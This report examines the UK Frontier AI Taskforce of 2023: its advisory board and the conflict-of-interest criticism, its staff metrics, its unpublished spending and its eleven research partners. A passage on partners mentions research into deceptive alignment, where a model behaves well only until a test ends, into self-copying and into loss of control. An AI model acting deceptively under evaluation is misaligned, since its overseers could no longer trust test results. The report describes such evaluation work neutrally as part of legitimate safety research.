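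There is little evidence of what the board did or how much influence any of its members had. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the members would "guide and shape" the Taskforce's work, but neither their statement nor the first progress report records a meeting or a piece of advice. The members may have advised Hogarth privately, and the security officials in particular would have had good reasons not to publish what they said.

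### Ties to AI companies and effective altruism

Two days before the summit, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that campaigns on technology and democracy. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) and the longer briefing behind it, The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), argued that people with ties to large technology companies and to effective altruism had too much influence over the Taskforce. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many of its members and donors consider a catastrophe caused by AI among the world's most important problems.

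The investigation concentrated on four people. Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had raised money from Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. Bengio's institute, Mila, had received $10 million from Google in several grants since 2016. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He had also been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He had shared a home with Open Philanthropy's executive director. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who was helping the Taskforce plan its research, had received grants from several funders linked to effective altruism.

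DSIT did not respond when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, or how its conflict-of-interest policy worked for people other than Hogarth. Government spokespeople had told reporters in September that effective altruism did not drive its AI policy, and that Clifford was not part of the core movement. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy said that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of the groups it funded supported strong regulation despite the industry's objections.

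The investigation found real connections, but presented some of them as more damning than they were. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million. The grants in The Citizens' briefing add up to roughly that, but the briefing doesn't separate research funding from personal income, and research grants normally pay for staff, students and equipment. Christiano's ties to Open Philanthropy weren't secret, since the briefing links to the funder's disclosure of its relationships with OpenAI. The investigation also left out the three security officials and the GP, who made up most of the board. The officials had professional reasons to worry about cyber-attacks and biological weapons, regardless of their views on effective altruism.

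Christiano also had a possible conflict of interest. On the day the Taskforce appointed him, it announced a partnership with ARC Evals, part of the organisation he had co-founded. Both choices were defensible, since he was a strong candidate for the board and ARC Evals had rare experience. But in its progress report, the Taskforce said only that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. It did not explain whether Christiano would stay out of discussions about ARC.

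The critics were also right that a small group of people who know one another can share assumptions without anyone acting corruptly. If most of the outside AI experts believe that extreme risks deserve priority, they are less likely to ask whether public money would do more good elsewhere. This is a better argument for broadening the board than for excluding the people The Citizens named, because very few researchers at the time had tested frontier models, and many of those had worked for the companies or taken money from these funders.

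Less has been published about Clifford than about Hogarth. His register omits his place on the Taskforce's board, and its only conflict terms are for a later post as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities, which he took up in January 2025. It does show that he had invested in the defence AI company Helsing and in Hogarth's firm, Plural. He also agreed in 2025 to sell his shares in Faculty, and has since done so. The register doesn't give the date he bought them, so it is unclear whether Clifford, the Taskforce's vice-chair, owned part of Faculty when the Taskforce hired it. As an adviser, he may have had no part in that decision.

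In its February 2024 report, the House of Lords committee asked for stronger governance and transparency in DSIT and the AI Safety Institute to protect them from regulatory capture. The question of regulatory capture came up again in 2026, when Clifford joined Anthropic as managing director for international affairs (The Stack, *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*). He at first planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, which had a commercial licence with Anthropic. Anthropic said he had played no part in those dealings (The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*), but Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it a clear conflict of interest. Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). The dispute came almost three years after the Taskforce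 ended and is not evidence that he acted improperly in 2023.

### The Vaccine Taskforce comparison

When ministers appointed Hogarth, they promised that his Taskforce would operate with "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. Delegated authority means permission to make decisions, usually including spending decisions, without asking someone more senior to approve each one. The government had set up the Vaccine Taskforce in spring 2020 and put Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, in charge. She reported to the Prime Minister, and her team agreed to buy vaccines from several developers before anyone knew which would work.

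The two taskforces had a similar design. Each had an investor from outside government as its chair, a direct line to the Prime Minister, and a mix of specialists and civil servants who had to work quickly. But the Vaccine Taskforce had billions of pounds to spend on a product that companies wanted to sell, and it could measure its success in doses. Hogarth's Taskforce had £100 million and relied on AI companies voluntarily letting it examine their most valuable products. It was also trying to build knowledge, which is harder to hand over than a vaccine. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the Lords committee that a small central team can absorb specialist knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation. He also wondered why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence, since similar work in the United States was part of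 defence.

By September the government was describing the Taskforce's authority more modestly. The progress report said that the Taskforce would move fast but that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The Treasury controlled its spending as it did the rest of DSIT's, and the spending would appear in the department's ordinary accounts. Munby was the Accounting Officer, the official personally answerable to Parliament for whether a department spends its money properly and gets good value for it. DSIT's ministers also remained accountable to Parliament for what the Taskforce did.

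These rules don't necessarily contradict the June promise. The Treasury routinely lets departments spend up to certain limits without asking, and a Permanent Secretary can let other officials approve spending within those limits. But neither announcement says how much the Taskforce could spend without further approval, or which decisions Hogarth could take alone. Its speed most likely came from the Prime Minister's support rather than from any special legal or financial power, since departments can usually hire quickly when Downing Street presses them to.

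### What the chair could decide, and Ollie Ilott's job

Hogarth had considerable influence over the Taskforce's direction. He told peers that "we have chosen" to put national security risks first, he recruited researchers and partners, and he could take a problem directly to the Prime Minister. But he could not commit public money on his own authority, his appointments had to follow the department's rules, and he could not require an AI company to hand over a model or delay a release.

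Hogarth also did not head the civil service chain of command. According to the ministerial statement of 19 September, the researchers worked alongside a team of civil servants under a Senior Responsible Officer, the official who answers for delivering a government programme. This officer reported to Munby. The Taskforce therefore had two lines of accountability. Hogarth answered to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary for the mission, while the officials answered through Munby to Parliament for the money. This protected public funds but made Hogarth dependent on the civil servants to turn his priorities into contracts, jobs and computing power.

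Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director, led those civil servants. He came from Downing Street, where he had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, the small team that manages the flow of papers and decisions on home affairs. Before that he led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, and teams working on Brexit negotiations and legislation. Ministers did not say whether he was also the Senior Responsible Officer.

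Ilott's experience complemented Hogarth's. Hogarth, an investor with another job, could attract researchers and set priorities, but the taskforce also needed someone who knew whose approval a contract required and how to get it before the summit. In the progress report, Hogarth compared Ilott's energy to that of General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the American atomic bomb project, and admitted that he was still learning to speak "civil service".

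## Staff and money in the progress reports and public accounts

Hogarth published two progress reports while he chaired the Taskforce, on 7 September and 30 October 2023, when by his count it was 11 and 18 weeks old. They are the fullest public record of whom the Taskforce hired, but neither includes a figure for its spending.

### Letters to investors

"Effective start-ups send regular updates to investors," Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report, explaining the model he was following. Such updates usually report growth, introduce new staff and ask the reader for help, and Hogarth did all three. He wrote in the first person, called the second report a "blog", and recommended a new colleague's doctoral thesis to readers who still had energy at the end.

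Such a letter normally also tells investors how much money the company has left and how fast it is spending it. Hogarth didn't give the equivalent figures to taxpayers, who funded the Taskforce. The first report referred readers to DSIT's annual accounts, which came out in September 2024, ten months after the Taskforce ended.

Hogarth was also reporting on his own performance. The names in the reports are fairly reliable, because the people and organisations he listed could have corrected him in public. His totals are harder to check, since nobody outside the Taskforce had the information to recalculate them.

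The total Hogarth cared about most was his research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. He used it as a measure of "state capacity", meaning the government's ability to do difficult work with its own people, because he wanted to show critics of government that Britain was building it. He quoted two of these critics in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had said in May 2023 that AI was so complicated that nobody in government could get it right. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought the public sector lacked the will to lead on innovation.

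### Counting years instead of people

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had one frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience. The team's combined experience was "over 50 years" by 7 September and 150 years by 30 October. In February 2024, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), the third report in the series, gave a January figure of 168 years and called the measure "our core KPI" (key performance indicator).

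He was less committed to this measure in September, when he wrote only that "if this is our metric", the Taskforce had increased state capacity about tenfold. In October he wrote that the Taskforce had promised in its first report to hold itself accountable by tracking this number, but the report contained no such promise. The measure therefore became an official target after it had already produced a good result.

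| Date | Years of experience | Number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 | Not given |
| Autumn 2023, undated answer to Parliament | Not given | 14 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | Not given |
| January to February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | Not given | Over 30 |

Hogarth's arithmetic is correct. The team's combined experience rose from 3 to 50 years, about 17 times and somewhat more than the order of magnitude he claimed, and then tripled to 150. The first multiple is so large mainly because the team started with one person. Measured in years added, the Taskforce grew much faster in the autumn. It gained about 47 years in the first 11 weeks, or four a week, and then 100 in the next seven, or 14 a week. Between November and January, after the summit, the Institute added only 18.

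In September Hogarth also said he planned to "scale up the team by another order of magnitude". He gave no deadline and did not say whether he meant people or years of experience. If he meant years, the target was about 500, and the Taskforce had reached 30 per cent of it by the time it became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 he was aiming for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of that year. If they had the same average experience as his team at the time, they would have had roughly 365 to 440 years in total, still short of 500.

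A total of 150 years says little about the size of a team. Imagine three teams:

- ten full-time researchers with 15 years of experience each
- fifty full-time researchers with three years each
- ten professors with 15 years each, who come in one day a week

Each of the three teams has a combined 150 years of experience, so they are equal by Hogarth's measure. The first would be good at deciding which tests to run, but could only run a few at a time. The second could run many more, but might struggle to design them. The third would have the first team's knowledge and the working hours of two full-time employees. These differences matter because several of the people Hogarth named had other jobs.

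It also depends on what counts as experience "at the frontier of AI". Someone with 15 years of it in 2023 would have started in 2008, long before models like the one behind ChatGPT existed. Hogarth must therefore have included earlier work on machine learning, unless the team was much larger than the published headcounts suggest. He may also have counted doctoral research, since the one researcher in the June figure had paused a PhD to join the department. He did not say how he treated part-time staff or people on loan from partner organisations.

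The total years of experience can rise without any hiring, because a team of 20 that stays together gains five years of experience in three months. The total also excludes most of the other people a testing team needs, such as a specialist in dangerous viruses who has never worked on AI or a software engineer from a bank.

There was a reasonable case for counting years of experience, since a headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as the leader of a major research group, and experienced researchers help to attract others. But Hogarth could easily have published the number of full-time researchers as well, so that readers could work out the average.

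### How many researchers there were

The only headcount from the Taskforce's own lifetime seems to be in a written answer to a parliamentary question about how many AI researchers worked in DSIT. The department replied that it "currently has 14 researchers" in the Taskforce and meant to hire more. The answer is undated on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, but it uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, so it almost certainly dates from the eight weeks between 7 September and 2 November, when the Taskforce had that name.

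These 14 people had an average of nearly 11 years of experience if they were the team of late October, but fewer than four if they were the team of early September. In the second case, the Taskforce must have hired many more people, or much more senior ones, in the following weeks.

Later reports help narrow down the number of researchers. In February 2024 Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers. With 168 years of experience between them, they averaged a little over seven years each. At that average, 150 years would mean about 20 people, so the Taskforce most likely ended with between 14 and 20 researchers. This was a real achievement in under five months, but the team was a good deal smaller than "150 years" might suggest.

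By May the number of technical researchers had passed 30, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Hogarth gave only the headcount and didn't explain why he had left out years of experience, which he had called his core measure three months earlier. Headcount is more useful for an organisation that has started testing models, because it is a better measure of how much work the staff can do.

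The researchers were a small part of the department's AI staff. Sarah Munby, the Permanent Secretary, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December that about 120 people worked in dedicated AI teams, in a department of a little over 2,000 (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Most of them must have been in other jobs, such as policy and administration.

The government changed the meaning of Hogarth's number when it repeated it in a House of Lords debate on 4 December 2023. Its speaker told peers that "senior officialdom" had started with three years of "PhD-level experience in AI safety" and now had 150. Hogarth had counted experience in frontier AI, a much wider field. A researcher who had spent ten years making models more capable would add ten years to Hogarth's total, but might have no experience in safety. The same speaker said Britain "probably" had the greatest concentration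 of AI safety researchers working for any government. This may well have been true, because few governments had hired any, but the speaker gave no figure for another country.

The June baseline also covers only DSIT. Other parts of government may have employed people with relevant experience, including GCHQ and the Downing Street data science team that supplied the Taskforce with computing power. The rise from 3 to 150 is therefore a better measure of how DSIT changed than of how much expertise the whole government gained.

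### Who came, and how long they stayed

Nitarshan Rajkumar was the only researcher already in the department. Donelan had recruited him as her AI policy adviser, and he joined in April 2023, two months before Hogarth. By July he and Hogarth were hiring for the Taskforce together. Hogarth credited him with influencing much of the government's early investment in AI safety and called for more people like him.

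Yarin Gal, whom Computer Weekly described as the Taskforce's first research director, came from Oxford, where he led a machine learning research group. He kept his post as an associate professor, so he evidently worked for the Taskforce part-time, but the reports don't show how he divided his week. He was still a research director in May 2024.

David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, had a more limited role, which Computer Weekly called "consultative". He was to help the Taskforce plan its research programme in the months before the summit. His research group worked on alignment and on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. In February 2024 Hogarth announced that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy after six months.

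The second report introduced two more people. One was Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, including regulation of frontier AI and safety rules for the company's future systems. She is the clearest example of someone leaving a leading AI company to join the Taskforce. By May 2024 she was the Institute's chief technology officer.

Rumman Chowdhury was to develop the Taskforce's work on safety infrastructure and the effects of AI on society. She had led Twitter's team on the ethics and accountability of machine learning, and in 2023 she helped run what Hogarth described as the largest public red-teaming event for generative AI, at the hacker conference DEF CON. She was also chief executive of Humane Intelligence, which she had co-founded. Her background would have partly addressed the complaint that the Taskforce had too few people who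 studied social harms.

Chowdhury's appointment did not last. Hogarth wrote in February that she and the Institute would "find other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects. He said he had announced her in October as a research director, but the October report described her only as "working with the Taskforce", so readers could not tell whether her role was full-time, part-time or advisory.

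Of the four outside researchers Hogarth introduced by name in the two reports, two had left by early February 2024, and one of the two who stayed had kept a university post. Short appointments were not necessarily a mistake. Krueger's role was temporary from the start, and having a professor for six months may be better than not having one at all. However, the Taskforce's list of well-known names exaggerated how many senior people it could rely on from month to month.

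Less is known about the rest of the team. In the first report, Hogarth said it included people with experience at Microsoft and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in California, as well as the organisations already mentioned. He did not say how many came from each or how long they had worked there.

### Recruiting without competitive pay

Hogarth wrote in October that persuading leading AI researchers to join the government had been the Taskforce's hardest challenge so far. Pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned", and AI companies could also offer prestige and the chance to learn from some of the best people in the field. He wrote that the Taskforce couldn't compete on pay but could compete on "mission".

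Neither report includes a salary or a pay range. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* describes the two vacancies the Taskforce advertised that month but does not mention pay either, so it is unclear whether the Taskforce paid ordinary civil service rates or had permission to offer more. One vacancy was for a senior research engineer with an excellent knowledge of training, adapting or evaluating advanced models. The other was for a senior software engineer to build tools for the team when nothing suitable was on the market.

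The Taskforce's other attraction was the work itself. Hogarth told researchers that they would be joining the first team inside any G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models, and that they could help hold companies accountable. In the first report he had promised them the same resources for safety research as at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, which was ambitious because the team was still arranging its access to models and computers.

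Personal networks also helped the Taskforce recruit. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been telling their contacts to join, and people who had used their "goodwill with company leaders" to promote the Taskforce. This was a quick way to find people with rare skills, but it also made new staff more likely to know one another and share the same views, the problem critics had raised about the advisory board.

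Donelan told MPs in December that people said everyone who truly understood the field could fit into one train carriage. Most of them had worked for AI companies or owned shares in them. Munby said DSIT had therefore set up a conflicts-of-interest team for the Taskforce, so that it could check new staff thoroughly and still hire them quickly. The checks varied with how much influence each person had over policy. She did not plan to publish declarations of interests beyond those the civil service normally required. When the MP Rebecca Long Bailey said that Parliament would just have to take Munby's word for it, Munby replied that the process usually worked that way.

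The pitch had some success, and one of its best results was the recruitment of Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In July 2023, a potential recruit had told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might get some good people, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving joined the Institute as a research director in February 2024, after the Taskforce had ended.

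### Following the £100 million

In September 2023 ministers still described the £100 million as start-up funding, as the UK government had in April. That month a peer asked what the government was doing to help the Taskforce build safe frontier models. Viscount Camrose replied for the government in a written answer that the Taskforce was "not competing with the labs" in building them. This ruled out the most expensive use of the money. He did not say how much the Taskforce had spent.

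DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) covers the year to 31 March 2024, which includes the whole life of the Taskforce and the first five months of the Institute. DSIT lists the summit and the Institute among its achievements, but the report's summary of expenditure has no line for the Taskforce or the Institute.

The Taskforce's spending isn't shown separately, mostly because of how DSIT presents its accounts. DSIT lists spending separately for each agency or public body outside the core department, but groups the core department's own spending under a few broad headings. ARIA, the research-funding agency, therefore has its own entry, with spending of just £8.7 million. The Taskforce was part of the core department, so its costs are included in the broader totals. One heading, "Science and Research", came to £1,960 million, almost twenty times the Taskforce's entire budget.

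DSIT's explanation of where it spent less than planned lists only the largest differences, such as £121 million for a Met Office supercomputer. The smallest item listed is £11.4 million, so the Taskforce could have underspent by several million pounds without appearing there.

The whole departmental group spent about £13 billion that year. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, gives the same rounded total in its introduction to the department for MPs, *DSIT overview 2023-24* (2024). If the Taskforce and the Institute had spent the full £100 million in 2023–24, it would have been less than 1 per cent of that total. The sum is larger relative to the government's other spending on AI. A minister put that spending at more than £2.5 billion over ten years, an average of about £250 million a year, according to PublicTechnology's *Government has spent £2.5bn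 on AI in past decade* (2023).

The Taskforce's progress reports, the ministerial answers and DSIT's summary of expenditure give no total for the Taskforce's spending, and neither does Donelan's letter of 2 November to the Lords committee about the change to the Institute. It is therefore not possible to say how much of the £100 million the Taskforce used, or how it divided the money between staff, contracts and equipment.

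A rough calculation can still suggest an upper limit on staff costs. Employing 20 researchers for the Taskforce's full 20 weeks under Hogarth, at a generous £300,000 a year each including overheads, would have cost about £2.3 million. Another 50 officials at £100,000 a year each would have added about £1.9 million. These assumptions are invented, and probably too high for the researchers, since most of them arrived partway through. The total is still only about 4 per cent of the budget.

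The Taskforce probably spent little of the rest on computing. It worked with the Downing Street data science team to get the computers it needed at first. In October Hogarth listed support for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, among the Taskforce's achievements. But Isambard-AI was the first part of the AI Research Resource, a national computing facility for researchers, and UKAuthority reported that the separate £900 million for computing covered this facility. Isambard-AI had also not been built when the Taskforce ended.

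DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request put the summit's cost at £27.7 million in 2023–24, which is more than the Taskforce's staff could have cost. The response doesn't say which budget covered this, but it would have used more than a quarter of the Taskforce's money. Hogarth wrote of "the Taskforce and Summit teams" as two groups within DSIT, which suggests that they had separate budgets but doesn't prove it.

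The remaining expense was contracts with outside organisations. Soon after the Institute took over, for example, it bought research services for biological evaluations of AI with access to tools, according to a procurement notice (DSIT, 2024). The Taskforce had engaged eleven partners by the end of October, several of them only weeks earlier. Unless these contracts were unexpectedly large, most of the £100 million was probably still unspent when the Taskforce became the Institute. This would also fit the £100 million that Donelan listed in 2024 as an investment in the Institute, which may have been the same money.

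A team that has existed for four months usually can't spend £100 million well, and the Taskforce would have wasted money if it had tried to do so before the summit. An underspend would therefore not necessarily have been a failure, but it would make the headline figure a poor guide to how much work the Taskforce did.

### The claim to be the world's largest funder

In its plan for the Institute, the UK government claimed that no other country had set up a public body for advanced AI safety before the Taskforce, or was investing as much. At the December hearing before MPs, Donelan said that Britain was investing more than any other nation in AI safety, and later that it had "invested" more. Neither she nor the government gave a figure for another country when making these claims.

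The British side of the comparison has two problems. First, when ministers announced the £100 million, it was meant to pay for infrastructure and AI in public services as well as safety. They never published how much was for each purpose. If a third had gone to safety, Britain's figure would have been £33 million, but the actual share may have been higher or lower. Second, the £100 million was a commitment, but Donelan's "have invested" implies that it had already been spent by December 2023, which is doubtful.

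Foreign spending is even harder to count. Governments use university grants, standards bodies and defence programmes to fund research on making AI reliable, often without calling it AI safety. A fair comparison would need to use a common definition, cover the same period and treat promised money the same way for every country. Ministers offered none of this, so the broad claim that Britain spent more public money on AI safety than anyone else remains unproven.

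The narrower claim that Britain had publicly committed more money than any other country to a government body for testing the most advanced models is much more plausible, largely because hardly any other country had such a body. Even a fraction of £100 million could therefore have put Britain first. The United States announced its own institute in the week of the Bletchley summit, and Donelan told MPs that officials in Brussels expected the European Union's AI Office to take two to three years to become fully functional.

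## The eleven research partners and what they were engaged to do

The Taskforce probably never had more than about 20 researchers of its own, so it turned to outside organisations for much of the work it wanted to show at the summit. It named eleven in less than eight weeks and called them all partners, though their arrangements ranged from a contract worth almost half a million pounds to a relationship that Hogarth described only as "engaging with the team".

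| Partner | Announced in 2023 | Form of the arrangement | Known contracts in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | 7 September | "Working closely" | None |
| Redwood Research | 7 September | "Engaging with the team" | None |
| RAND | 7 September | "Engaging" with two named researchers and their team | None |
| Trail of Bits | 7 September | "Deep collaboration" under paid contracts | £164,700 and £406,100 |
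| Collective Intelligence Project | 7 September | Secondment of its two co-founders | None |
| Center for AI Safety | 7 September | "Working with" its director and team | None |
| Advai | 18 or 19 October | Paid contract | £122,870 |
| Gryphon Scientific | 18 or 19 October | Paid contract | £52,776 |
| Faculty | 18 or 19 October | Paid contract | £487,325 |
| Apollo Research | 30 October | "Working with" | None |
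| OpenMined | 30 October | "Working with" | None |

The five known contracts come to about £1.23 million, a little over 1 per cent of the Taskforce's £100 million. Trail of Bits and Faculty received 86 per cent of the contract total. The figures come from official contract notices, which are better evidence of dates and sums than a press release. The notices record what DSIT agreed to buy, but not how well the work turned out.

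No 2023 contract notice has been found for the other seven partners. They may still have been paid, since a grant or a small payment might not have required a notice. DSIT (2024) published monthly lists of its payments above £25,000 for August to December 2023, which would be the best place to look for larger payments.

### Autonomous behaviour and loss of control

ARC Evals was already testing whether frontier models could operate and copy themselves without human help. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth said his team would work with ARC Evals before the summit to assess "risks just beyond the frontier", meaning dangers that existing models did not yet pose but their successors might. ARC Evals' step-by-step tests suited this work because they could show when a model that failed a whole task had come close to completing it.

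Hogarth gave Redwood Research and RAND no separate task. He wrote that the Taskforce would engage with both "in driving forward this agenda", but didn't specify how closely they would work together. Redwood is a small American non-profit that works on AI safety. RAND is a much larger research organisation that has long advised the American government on defence. Hogarth named two RAND researchers, Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton.

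RAND's European arm has since worked for the Taskforce's successor. DSIT hired RAND Europe in December 2025 to monitor the use and risks of AI in critical national infrastructure, according to the department's *Order Form* (2025). *CNI Monitoring*, from the tender-tracking site Stotles, lists the contract's value as £348,959.

Apollo Research, which joined the list on 30 October, studied deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its makers' aims but does not. This is hard to test for because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only until the test ends. In its second progress report, the Taskforce said it had been working with Apollo to understand how people might lose control of AI systems. The work must have started well before the announcement, since Apollo's results were ready for the summit two days later.

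Apollo Research said in *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce*, published on 11 October 2023, that it had sent the Taskforce two policy recommendations. Apollo was therefore advising the Taskforce on its future at about the same time as it was working with it, and it stood to gain if the government commissioned more evaluations. Specialists often advise governments on fields they earn a living from, but readers of the recommendations had no official notice that Apollo was a partner until almost three weeks later.

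### Biology and help for novices

The Taskforce hired Faculty to study "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023), which reproduces much of the government's October notice, describes the task as finding out how much large language models could help "a novice bad actor" and how future systems might increase the risk.

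To measure uplift, researchers have to compare what people can do with and without the model. A chatbot that recites dangerous facts from a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. It gives much more if it can explain why a beginner's attempt failed and suggest what to try next. The government did not say which kinds of harm Faculty would study.

Faculty, which builds AI software and advises organisations on using it, had worked for the British government for nearly a decade. It had helped the NHS build an early warning system for Covid-19 and the Home Office detect Islamic State propaganda online. Its contract with the Taskforce ran from 5 September to 3 November, the day after the summit ended, according to the government's procurement website Contracts Finder (2023).

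Gryphon Scientific was an American consultancy with experience in public health and defence against biological weapons. DSIT paid it to study how far large language models could speed up life sciences research, according to the department's notice on Contracts Finder. A model that helps an honest laboratory work faster might also help someone who wants to make a weapon, and the Taskforce presumably chose a biodefence company because it wanted to know about both the benefits and the risk.

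Gryphon's two-month contract was worth £52,776, less than Trail of Bits earned in an average week of its second contract. The government spent little on the one contract it explicitly described as being about biology, even though Hogarth had named biological threats as one of his two main examples of frontier risk. Some of Faculty's work may also have been about biology.

### Cybersecurity and safeguards

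Trail of Bits, an American cybersecurity company, was the first partner to receive a known contract. It began work on 24 July, five weeks after the government announced Hogarth's appointment, and had four weeks to develop "structured foundation evaluations around cyber capabilities", according to Contracts Finder. This first contract had ended by 7 September, when Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce was "kicking off" a deep collaboration with the company.

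The second contract ran for six weeks from 18 September and had the same description but a more ambitious title, DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023). Evaluations can show what a particular model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program. To estimate the effect on national security, researchers would also have to judge who might obtain such models, what they would attack, and how well the targets could defend themselves. Trail of Bits may have done both, but the notices don't describe the final work.

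Heidy Khlaaf led the project for Trail of Bits. She specialised in checking software for systems where a fault could kill people or cause other serious harm, and at OpenAI she had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code.

Advai, a British company, looks for weaknesses in AI systems so that their owners can fix them. The October notice mentioned "risks around current safeguards", the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers, but did not link this subject to a particular company. Advai is the most likely candidate, because the government gave the other two contractors different tasks. Contracts Finder lists Advai's contract as running from 25 September to 20 November and describes the work only as research into a "unique capability" of the company.

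In his post about the partnership, Carruthers wrote that Advai had grown out of contracts with the Ministry of Defence. One defence research contract, awarded in January 2023 and listed on Contracts Finder, was worth £314,434, more than twice the value of its Taskforce contract. Advai therefore relied less on AI companies for income than a specialist in testing their models might have, though it did rely on the government.

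### Social effects and research infrastructure

The Collective Intelligence Project was a non-profit that developed new ways for society to govern technology. Its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined the Taskforce on secondment, a temporary loan from their own organisation. Hogarth said they would help develop "a range of social evaluations for frontier models", but did not list any.

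The second progress report linked to the project's work on "publicly sourced constitutions", which are written principles for an AI model that draw on the views of ordinary people. Hogarth did not mention the secondments again in that report, but the two women gave the Taskforce some of the expertise in social questions that peers found missing from its advisory board.

The Center for AI Safety had the vaguest task. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, and his team were to "interface with and enable the broader scientific community" before the summit. The Center did safety research and provided resources to other researchers, but this task sounds more like outreach than testing.

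OpenMined, a non-profit, was to build technical infrastructure that governments and AI organisations could share for safety research. The infrastructure was meant to help with a lack of trust between them. An AI company does not want outsiders to copy its model, and a government may not want the company to see its test questions, especially if they concern biological weapons or the company could train the model to answer them well.

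OpenMined's account of the partnership repeats Hogarth's figures and quotes his report, so it does little to confirm them independently. Later projects are better evidence that OpenMined's technology was useful. Its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and the AI Safety Institute. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where software can run without the computer's owner reading it. The team put an open-source model into one, as a stand-in for Anthropic's own models, and tested it on biology questions held by the Institute.

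Two outside evaluators have since used OpenMined's software to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. One was Singapore's AI safety institute. Britain's institute did not take part, although Britain had been an early partner in the work.

### How DSIT chose its contractors

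DSIT hired all four contractors that autumn without an open competition. In *AI Safety Research Services*, its fuller notice about Faculty, DSIT wrote that the services "can only be supplied by Faculty owing to technical reasons". Procurement law allowed departments to skip a competition when only one supplier could do the work. DSIT listed price as the criterion for choosing between bids, but received only one tender, from Faculty.

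The department gave the same reason for Trail of Bits' second contract, changing only the company's name. Contracts Finder lists this contract as a purchase under an existing framework agreement, which can involve a small competition, but DSIT's *Framework Award Form* confirms it was a direct award. The department removed the itemised prices and the signatories' names before publishing the form.

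The explanation may be true. In 2023 very few organisations had tested frontier models at all, and each of these contractors had a different speciality. But DSIT never described the "unique capability" it said Faculty, Trail of Bits and Advai each had, so outsiders can't judge whether another supplier could have done the same work. For example, RAND or Gryphon might have been able to study how models help novices.

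Speed would have been a more convincing reason, because the summit was eight weeks away when Faculty started and a competition could have taken much of that time. But procurement law's separate exception for extreme urgency covered only events a department could not have foreseen, and the government itself had chosen the summit date.

Faculty's contract attracts particular suspicion because Marc Warner, its chief executive, was quoted in the UK government's press release of 24 April. He called the initial funding "welcome" and said that the public and private sectors urgently needed to work together on foundation models. Faculty had a contract from the same fund a little over four months later.

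The quotation is weak evidence of favouritism. Governments routinely ask well-known industry figures to endorse an announcement, and Faculty was an obvious choice after its earlier public work. The same press release quoted Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute, which did not become one of the eleven partners. Warner's appearance shows that ministers knew Faculty and that he supported their plan, but not that they had promised him anything.

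The government announced its partnership with Faculty in October, but DSIT had concluded the contract on 5 September, two days before a progress report that listed six partners without Faculty. A week after the contract was concluded, Hogarth was still waiting for the sale of his investments to finish, so he may have owned shares in Faculty when DSIT hired it.

### Why the Taskforce bought in evaluators

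The Taskforce needed results by 1 November, and a contractor with a team already in place could start much sooner than new civil servants. It also needed specialists in biology, cybersecurity and deception, and could hardly have recruited a full team across all three before the summit. If a contractor's work was disappointing, the Taskforce could let the contract end. The last of the five contracts expired on 20 November.

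Buying expertise may not have saved money. Faculty's fee would have paid for almost ten researchers for two months, if each cost £300,000 a year including overheads. The larger problem may have been that the people who ran the experiments left with much of their practical knowledge, including what they had tried without success. Unless civil servants worked closely with them, the government would have to hire the same people again.

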